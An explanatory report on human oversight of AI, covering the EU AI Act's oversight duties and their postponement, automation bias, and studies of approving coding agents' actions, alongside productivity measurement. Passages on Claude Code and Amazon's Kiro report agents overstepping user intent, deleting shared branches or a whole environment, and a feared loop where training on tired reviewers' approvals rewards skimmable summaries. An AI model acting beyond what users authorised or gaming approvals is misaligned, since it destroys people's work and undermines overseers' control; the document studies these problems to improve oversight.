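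The Act lets employers decide how to organise oversight. The IAPP warns that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart does not show whether the HR manager understands the tool, has the authority to overrule it, or has time to review files.

Article 26 has some counterpart to three of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose for effective oversight. The authority it requires gives the reviewer causal power, the competence and training give her epistemic access, and the "support" could include the time and manageable workload that help her stay attentive. It has no counterpart to the fourth condition, fitting intentions. It does not mention her targets or pay, so the manufacturer could train her well and then reward her for filling vacancies within a week. It also does not protect her from dismissal for overruling the tool, as the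 Platform Work Directive would if she worked for a platform. According to Osborne Clarke's text, however, EU countries may adopt rules more favourable to workers.

A breach of either article can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For smaller companies, the limit is whichever amount is lower. In July 2026, the EU extended this lower limit to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as companies too large to be small or medium-sized enterprises but with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. If the manufacturer has a turnover of €80 million, its maximum fine would be €2.4 million.

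### A later start

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as the CV tool | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| In regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

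The lawmakers' reasons were that the technical standards were late and so were the national authorities that are supposed to supervise companies. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard can presume that it complies with the part of the Act that the standard covers. Without one, it has to work out for itself what "effectively overseen" means and may have to rebuild its product later. As of July 2026, the standards for high-risk systems were still not ready. The amending law requires the Commission to have supporting measures in place in time, to request standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product rules, and to issue guidelines on Article 26 as well. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own guide to Article 14.

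This is a reasonable case for giving providers more time. It is weaker for employers, who do not need a product standard to train a recruiter or let her reinstate an applicant. The delay also leaves applicants at risk from poorly supervised tools for another 16 months.

For some applicants, it could last much longer. The Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If the provider sells the first copy of its CV tool in November 2027, it can go on selling the same model without meeting Article 14. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so the manufacturer would apparently escape Article 26 as well. This gives both companies a reason to avoid redesigning the tool, even to improve oversight. Public authorities have less room, since systems intended for their use must comply by 2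 August 2030 in any case. (The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms the new starting dates but still gives the old cut-off of 2 August 2026 for existing systems.)

The amending law also weakened the AI literacy duty, which has applied to providers and deployers of all AI systems since February 2025. They originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must only "support the development" of AI literacy and need not guarantee any particular level. The lawmakers argued that the stricter duty burdened companies, especially smaller ones. Article 26 still requires proper training for people who oversee high-risk systems, but until December 2027 the manufacturer's only training duty under the Act is the weakened literacy duty.

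South Korea and Vietnam passed their AI laws after the EU but put them into effect sooner. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers "high-impact" AI, including AI for hiring and loan decisions. Article 34 requires businesses that offer such AI to arrange for people to manage and supervise it, explain its results as far as is technically feasible, and keep records of their safety measures. An employer that only buys a hiring tool seems to count as a user, so the Korean law has no clear equivalent of the deployer's duties in Article 26 of the EU Act. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year for fines. Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, makes it a principle that people keep control of AI systems and can intervene in their decisions. Both laws are much less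 specific than Article 14 of the EU Act about what a reviewer must be able to do.

### Whether awareness is enough

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires providers to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but does not require providers to reduce it. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify reviewers, which a paragraph in the manual would fulfil.

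There is little evidence that such a paragraph would work. Skitka's students followed false directives despite a warning, and the pilots shut down a healthy engine despite a reminder. Neither experiment had a comparison group without the warning or reminder, so these may have helped a little.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter reading. Because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, they think providers must take measures that make automation bias less likely. They also note that the provider controls only some of its causes. For example, a software company can hide the CV tool's ranking until the recruiter has recorded her own view, but it can't stop her manager from giving her 500 applications on a Friday afternoon. The employer controls workload, training and accountability, but its duties in Article 26 do not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier would read the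 two articles together, so that the employer must deal with the causes it controls. This reading is plausible, but no court has considered it.

Enforcement would be difficult even on the stricter reading. One bad decision doesn't prove automation bias, because the recruiter might have made the same mistake without the tool. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists, who could examine the training materials or use time stamps to see how long each decision took. The employer may delete the logs after six months unless another law requires it to keep them longer, so they may be gone by the time a rejected applicant complains.

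Courts must also know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a provider that promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. If the tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise. The employer might still consider the process fair, and a court would apply discrimination law rather than the provider's percentage. With so few applicants, the ratio is also weak evidence of bias, since selecting one more woman would make the rates equal. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the same difference in rates.

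Another problem is that Article 14 mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion, which can lead recruiters to reject good recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier suspect that providers will therefore design their tools to encourage too much correction rather than too little, which would harm employers and some applicants. This could be the wrong priority in hiring, because the HR and banking professionals in the Commission's own experiment often ignored their tool's advice.

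Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to the current state of research, so that companies would have to keep up with it. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be the gold standard, but doubt that lawmakers would require such costly testing for every high-risk system.

Such a test could be affordable. A provider could give recruiters 400 suitable and 400 unsuitable applications, showing a misleadingly high rank on half of the unsuitable ones and no rank on the other half. If the recruiters accepted 60% of the unsuitable applicants with a high rank and 35% of those without, the rank would have raised the rate of wrong acceptances by 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10. At three minutes per file, the test would take 40 hours, which is a lot for one manufacturer but not for a provider with hundreds of customers.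 How well the result applied to each employer would still depend on its workload.

Article 14 may not apply to some tools. A provider can decide that a system in a listed field is not high-risk if, for instance, it only checks completed human assessments for unusual patterns. Laux and Ruschemeier object that such a tool can still influence the people it is supposed to support, and that no authority has to approve the provider's decision in advance. This exception would not cover the CV tool, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk under the Act. Even with full compliance with Articles 14 and 26, a decision can still count as automated under the GDPR if the recruiter relies heavily on the ranking.

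### Whether oversight rules protect bad tools

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, has a more basic objection. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials may use their discretion, and seven, including the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green finds that meaningful involvement in these seven generally means having reviewers who can overrule the algorithm, understand it and avoid depending on it. Article 14 has much the same aims.

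Green argues that most research shows that people are bad at this kind of oversight. Judges in several parts of the United States can freely overrule software that estimates a defendant's risk. They have often detained people whom it recommended for release, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Whether a judge was wrong to detain someone depends partly on how one weighs public safety against liberty. The racial difference is harder to defend, and it arose from the decisions of judges who were supposed to act as a safeguard.

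He also claims that oversight rules lead people to accept flawed tools. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both allowed risk scores in sentencing on the grounds that judges kept their discretion. Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, defended a child-welfare algorithm by saying it had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because staff were willing to use their own judgment. If staff can't reliably correct the algorithm, such assurances shift the blame to them and reduce the pressure to fix it.

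Green does not want to leave decisions to software alone. He proposes that an agency justify in writing why it should use an algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm. He would rule out any algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, whoever supervised it.

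The evidence is more mixed than Green's general conclusion suggests. He acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and the radiologists at Northwell Health corrected far more mistakes by their blood-clot tool than they introduced themselves. Such differences between tasks weaken the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but they are also further reason to require evidence in each case, as Green does.

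Defenders of the Act can reply that it does not rely on the reviewer alone. Oversight under Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and risk management. The provider therefore can't excuse a discriminatory CV tool by saying that a recruiter will catch its errors. The EDPS similarly treats oversight as one of several complementary safeguards.

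This answers only part of the objection. The provider of the CV tool checks its own compliance, and neither it nor the manufacturer has to publish evidence that recruiters catch the tool's errors. Nobody outside the two companies has to approve the tool before recruiters use it. The EDPS agrees with Green, warning that reliance on human reviewers can legitimise defective systems. It recommends adding institutional checks such as public evaluation and approval before deployment.

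### The Supervisor's advice

The EDPS report lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight. Two are that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected and that it will hand over to a person when it meets an unusual case. Three others are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions.

The other seven mistaken assumptions are about how people and systems work together. Organisations assume that automation does not affect human judgment, that a decision is not automated if someone supervises it, and that people and machines do better together. They also assume that reviewers have the authority to decide and a practical way to override the system, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a system's defects.

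England's school exams in 2020 illustrate the assumption about authority. The regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

The AI Act avoids some of these mistakes by acknowledging automation bias and requiring reviewers to have authority and a way to override the system. But it relies more on interpretation tools than the antidepressant experiment would justify, and it barely addresses the reviewer's motives.

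Many of the EDPS's recommended measures go beyond the Act's wording, but the manufacturer could adopt them now. It could set a minimum time for reviewing each application and train recruiters on cases that the tool got wrong. The EDPS cites research in which people who had experienced failures during training showed less automation bias, so this training is more promising than a warning. An outside auditor could check how often recruiters depart from the ranking. In Spain, an audit of VioGén, a police tool that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendations 95% of the time. Such a high rate is a reason to look more closely, but it does not prove that human review is only nominal.

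The EDPS also recommends a technique from airport security. Software occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. This keeps screeners alert and measures their catch rate. The manufacturer could do the same with invented applications, for instance by giving a well-qualified fictitious applicant a very low rank. If recruiters reinstated only 5 of 50 such applicants, the manufacturer would know that their power to override the tool was of little help to real applicants near the bottom of the list.

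## Approving the actions of coding agents

A programmer who uses a coding agent has to judge its work while it is still going on, whereas a recruiter who oversees a CV tool judges a ranking that the software has already finished. The programmer describes in ordinary language what she wants, such as a repair to a faulty checkout page, and the agent chooses the steps. It searches the project's files, edits them, runs tests and tries again if the tests fail. To do this, it runs commands on her computer, often with the same access she has.

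Some of those commands are hard or impossible to undo. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code. A user asked the agent to clean up "old branches" (separate lines of work on the code), and it issued a command to delete them from the shared server, although the user may have meant only local copies. Another agent tried to restructure a live database. Both agents were pursuing the user's goal but went further than the user intended. Coding agents therefore commonly show a proposed command and wait for the user to approve or reject it, which puts a human in the loop.

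One request is easy to check. But suppose the checkout repair needs 25 approvals, and the programmer gives the agent eight such tasks a day. She then has 200 requests to answer, which would take 100 minutes at 30 seconds each, or ten minutes at three seconds each. If she runs two agents at once, the number doubles. Real programmers face similar volumes. Anthropic describes dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes hundreds of prompts in a single session.

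The likely result is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The prompts make this worse because they usually show the command but not its effects. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of trouble with agents. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt had given the user too little information to judge the action.

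### What Anthropic measured

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). An earlier post had put the figure at 93%. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. Nearly half of users of the command-line version had written standing rules that allowed certain commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, which in practice permits almost anything.

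Anthropic now offers auto mode, an automated check that replaces the prompts. A second AI model compares proposed actions with what the user asked for, and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Reading files and editing the project skip this check because they carry little risk or are easy to reverse. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user. The manual prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, which moved those users from approving actions (in the loop) to supervising the agent (on the loop).

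To compare the check with people, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything harmful. The check then judged the same commands. Anthropic's published totals are enough to fill in the whole table.

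| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same.

The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second line of defence. They refused 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the check missed. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, so these commands seem to have been harder for people to recognise too. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, someone who saw only a few prompts might have read them more carefully.

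### How far the figures can be trusted

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more code changes. It also designed the check, and no outside group has repeated the experiment. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also wants independent confirmation of the company's wider security claims.

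The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code at risk, and could reasonably have assumed that nothing they approved would do damage. A programmer whose own customer database was at stake might check commands more carefully. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment for the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, part of the fall from 17% to 5% could be because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

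The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence still. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 commands are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of all commands, and one who caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%, so the rate hardly distinguishes excellent review from almost none. Users reject 3% of commands, so on this assumption most of what they reject is harmless, perhaps because the command was a poor way to do the job.

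Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison uses real work instead of an artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

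People did much better in an independent experiment with far fewer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action stopped about 60% of this overreach, while an automated reviewer stopped about 54%. The actions were everyday ones, such as spending money or deleting something, and overreach was far more frequent than a programmer would normally encounter. Even so, the result is evidence against treating 13.6% as a fixed limit on human attention.

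The check did worse on real errors in Anthropic's own tests, missing 17% of 52 actions in which Claude Code had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic concedes that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression", and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice is sensible, but the people who follow it will need to be more attentive than the testers were.

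### Prompts and plans

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users rejected 39% of these plans, thirteen times the rate for individual actions. A plan for the checkout page might include replacing the payment library, and the programmer is likely to have an opinion about that. She reads the plan before the work begins, when it is easy to change. A permission prompt interrupts her during another task and covers only one line of code.

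*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports a similar mismatch across the industry. Plans and previews of file changes give reviewers the most information, but most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed and surveyed programmers, who based their decisions on an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. A raw command shows little of this. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools make it clearer whether an action can be reversed and let users say whether they are refusing one command or the whole approach. They also warn tool makers against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

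The 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous steps, because nobody planted any in the plans. Most rejections may have been over matters of taste or because users had explained the task badly. The agent may also depart from a plan after the user approves it, yet *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites interviews in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's later actions.

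Still, the gap suggests asking people about aims and consequences and leaving routine commands to an automated check. A programmer with 25 minutes a day for approvals can spend seven and a half seconds on each of 200 commands, or five minutes on each of five important decisions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that takes this approach. Its agents may read files and edit the user's project freely, but need approval to submit a computing job or to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, where a change could alter the agents' own permissions. For longer tasks, a checkpoint partway through can help. In a study that Salerno and colleagues cite, 48 participants preferred this to confirming only at the end.

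Cutting the number of prompts does not by itself make people careful. A third group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the actions they were asked about. They faced about 11 prompts instead of 18, but stopped only about 40% of the overreach, less than either of the other groups. Yan compared the three arrangements as wholes, so the experiment can't show why. Having set rules may have made people feel protected.

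### Amazon's outages

Companies can also have someone review an agent's or programmer's finished change before it goes live. In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not check out or see prices. Amazon blamed a faulty software deployment. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* then described an internal briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a run of incidents. According to the newspaper, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

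Amazon denies that it introduced any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. It says that only one of the recent incidents involved such a tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. Amazon also says that the Financial Times has corrected some of its first claims. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the newspaper saw two versions of the document, and that someone had deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting.

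Both sides could be partly right about the rules. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, says Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, which requires two reviews and written documentation before any deployment. If these requirements apply to every change, whether or not AI was involved, they would tighten human review without being rules about AI.

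Mandatory sign-off may accomplish little if the senior engineer has no time for it. If ten colleagues each submit six changes a day and a proper review takes ten minutes, the senior engineer needs ten hours a day for reviews. More time would not necessarily have prevented the incident that Amazon describes, either. The engineer involved had already read the tool's advice and decided to follow it. A second engineer would have caught the mistake only by knowing that the wiki was out of date, which is again the problem of epistemic access.

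An earlier incident suggests that limiting an agent's access is a more reliable safeguard. In December 2025, according to the Financial Times, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let its coding agent Kiro make changes, and the agent deleted and rebuilt a whole environment. A tool that customers use to calculate their costs was unavailable for 13 hours. Amazon said that the engineer involved had broader access than expected, and it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems (The Stack). Narrower access would have prevented the deletion whether or not anyone was paying attention. Willison similarly wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

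### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 position paper, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The programmer has to pursue her own goal while approving the agent's actions, following its plan and anticipating side effects. The agent also produces text faster than she can read it. Over time, they argue, she loses the attention and skill that oversight requires, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators.

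They also describe a possible feedback loop. AI companies use people's approvals to evaluate and train their systems. A tired reviewer is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If the company counts that approval as success, training will favour such summaries, which make the next reviewer less careful. They present this as a risk and don't demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

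Their proposals fall into six groups.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The reviewer records her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent completes a unit of work and presents all the changes together |
| Behavioural monitoring | The employer checks whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same |
| Training and exercises | Staff regularly do the underlying task without AI |
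| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | The reviewer does not benefit from approving the work, and managers drop targets for sheer output |

One of three objections that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for users to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that users have to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The rise in Claude Code's approval rate from 93% to 97% does not suggest that users are becoming more selective, though the agent has also improved, so more of its actions may deserve approval.

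Another objection is that better explanations and activity logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but say that a tired person may not read them and that no interface can make up for a shift that is too long. The third objection is that people will no longer need to supervise agents once developers have trained them to act as users want. They answer that nobody has shown this can be done, and that training on the preferences of inattentive people could reward the wrong behaviour.

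Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi combine two kinds of decline in their argument. There is good evidence that people lose concentration during a session, and Anthropic's testers may be an example, but a break might restore it. The claim that people lose skill over months or years goes further. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi support it with research on other tasks and with programmers' own accounts. The colonoscopy studies give only mixed evidence that experts lose skill, while the experiments on learning to code with AI are more worrying for beginners.

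The paper leaves some room for checks like Anthropic's. It recommends automated checks for properties "that do not require judgement", so that people can concentrate on the rest. But deciding whether a user has authorised an action often requires judgment. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up" some code doesn't obviously give permission to overwrite its history. These are good cases to refer to a person, but the check can refer only those it identifies as uncertain.

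### Planted errors

Employers could plant errors to test the people who oversee agents, as airports do with their screeners. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call these errors "canaries". Anthropic's experiment was a one-off test of this kind, with one planted command per person.

To test a programmer who approves a coding agent's actions, the software would occasionally display a request that the agent never made, such as a command to delete the customer database. The programmer would pass by refusing it. If she approved it, nothing would run, and she would learn immediately that she had failed a test. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest that a failure could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining.

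If one of a programmer's 200 daily prompts were planted, she would face about 20 tests a month, too few to judge her fairly. If she caught 10, her true catch rate could be between about 27% and 73%. A team of 25 would produce 500 tests, enough to estimate the team's rate to within about 4 percentage points. The employer could also compare tests early and late in a session. With 250 of each, a fall like the one Anthropic reported, from 17% to 5%, would be clear and would help the employer decide when people should stop.

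Testing reviewers with planted dangerous commands may improve their vigilance as well as measure it. If one real command in 2,000 is dangerous and the employer plants one in every 200, reviewers encounter dangerous commands eleven times as often, which should make them harder to overlook. But the catch rate is then measured on reviewers who expect tests, and it may fall if the tests stop.

Staff could also learn to recognise the planted commands, or refuse anything unusual to protect their scores, so the employer should vary the tests and count needless refusals too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the results in performance reviews. Reporting only team averages to managers would reduce that risk but make it harder to see who needs a break.

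Some organisations use deliberate errors only in training. Business Standard describes exercises in which loan officers receive a misleading risk recommendation, or HR managers receive a biased shortlist, and must spot the problem and justify their response in writing. These exercises can teach people what errors look like, but they don't show how carefully people normally work, because participants know they are in an exercise.

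Where an automated check has replaced most approval prompts, an employer would have to plant errors in the work that people still review, such as plans and finished code. For example, a plan for the checkout page could include a step that erases past orders. The employer would then learn whether users who reject 39% of plans also notice the dangerous ones.

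## How employers measure what AI does to work

Planting errors in a coding agent's work can show an employer how carefully people check it, but not whether the agent has made the team more productive, which is usually why the employer bought it. Many employers don't seem to know whether it has. In a Banque de France survey from early 2026, 67% of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, but only 31% of those using it said they had already seen productivity gains (Genre and Parpais, 2026).

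AI's effects on work are hard to see, partly because people misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and counts of output can rise without a matching rise in value. Using AI can also take up other people's time. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes engineers who have to help colleagues with incomplete AI-made software, and open-source projects whose main developers lose time to poor submissions. When experienced staff leave, their employer may not notice what knowledge it has lost until something fails.

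### Developers who thought they were faster

These problems are easiest to study in software because programmers' tools record so much of their work. In the first half of 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

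The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, AI had increased their time by 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The slowdown result is now out of date, because the developers mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which better models have since replaced. The misjudgment matters more to employers, because many still ask staff whether a tool saves them time.

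METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers were 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

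Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them. AI would save her two hours in ten, or 20%. If she withholds those four tasks from the study, the researchers will measure no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

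METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks, and trials in which each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. It also plans to use questionnaires, despite their weaknesses. *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, a post on the blog VibecodedThis, reproduces a METR chart from early 2026 in which technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable. Those estimates may be right, but the developers in the first trial misjudged even whether AI helped or hindered them.

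### An order to double output

Counting finished work avoids the problem of self-assessment. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured as merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared version. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

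Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the order. Some of that increase came from changes across the whole company. He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier record and with co-workers in the same month, and estimated that AI use had raised output by about 46%. Output rose by roughly 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept growing with use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and the results varied with the statistical method.

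The developers don't appear to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the gain was small and not statistically significant in code projects from before 2022. The company's spending on its main AI tool also rose, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case because it had many new projects and no limits on AI spending.

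Reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total also grew, the percentages understate how much code went through without a human review. For every 100 pull requests before the order, the approximate numbers were:

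| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 145 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 100 |

People wrote comments on more pull requests than before, but about nine times as many had no human review. Someone who approved a change without comment may still have reviewed it properly, since a good change may need no comment. But the company's chosen measure would have looked just as good if nobody had read any of the code.

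The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the number of reversals per developer rose by about 40% at the level of AI use in April 2026, so there were more repairs to make. Reversals also happen only when someone notices a fault. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss outages, undiscovered defects, and code that will be hard to maintain.

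### From code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the work through to release, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It compares developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. Interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%. LeadDev reports an even larger gap, with 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases.

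Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, review it and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula with this elasticity shows what that implies, if AI and people start out equally important:

Output = (0.5 × AI⁻³ + 0.5 × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

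Both inputs start at 1, so output is 1. If AI's contribution rises to 2.8 and people do no more than before, output rises by 24%. If people also put in 20% more effort, output rises by 47%. Without that extra effort, even unlimited AI would raise output by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but on these numbers an employer would gain more from giving staff time to review and test than from generating more code.

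More releases don't necessarily mean more value either. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. Total usage can miss added value, since people have limited time for apps and a better one may displace another. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
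|---|---|---|
| Users' estimates | Whether people want to keep the tool | Time actually saved |
| Time per task | Speed on comparable work | Tasks that people withhold, and differences in quality |
| Commits or lines of code | Amount of code written | Whether anyone needs it |
| Merged pull requests | Changes that became part of the product | Their value, how well anyone reviewed them, and work such as design or mentoring |
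| Share reversed | Faults that someone noticed and undid | Undiscovered faults and the total amount of repair |
| Releases | Work that reached users | Whether users benefited |

### Ford's experienced engineers

Counts of finished work also don't show whether a company still has the knowledge to do the work well. In June 2026, Ford executives told reporters that the carmaker had hired about 350 veteran engineers over the previous three years. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* that the engineers train junior staff, reprogram AI tools that don't work well, and hold compulsory weekly design reviews to find likely failures before production.

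The evidence doesn't fully support the many headlines that said Ford had rehired people after AI failed to replace them. Some of the engineers were former employees, but others came from suppliers, and Ford said in a statement in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* that it added them "through internal promotions or new talent". Ford has not said how many had worked there before, or that it dismissed any of them because of AI.

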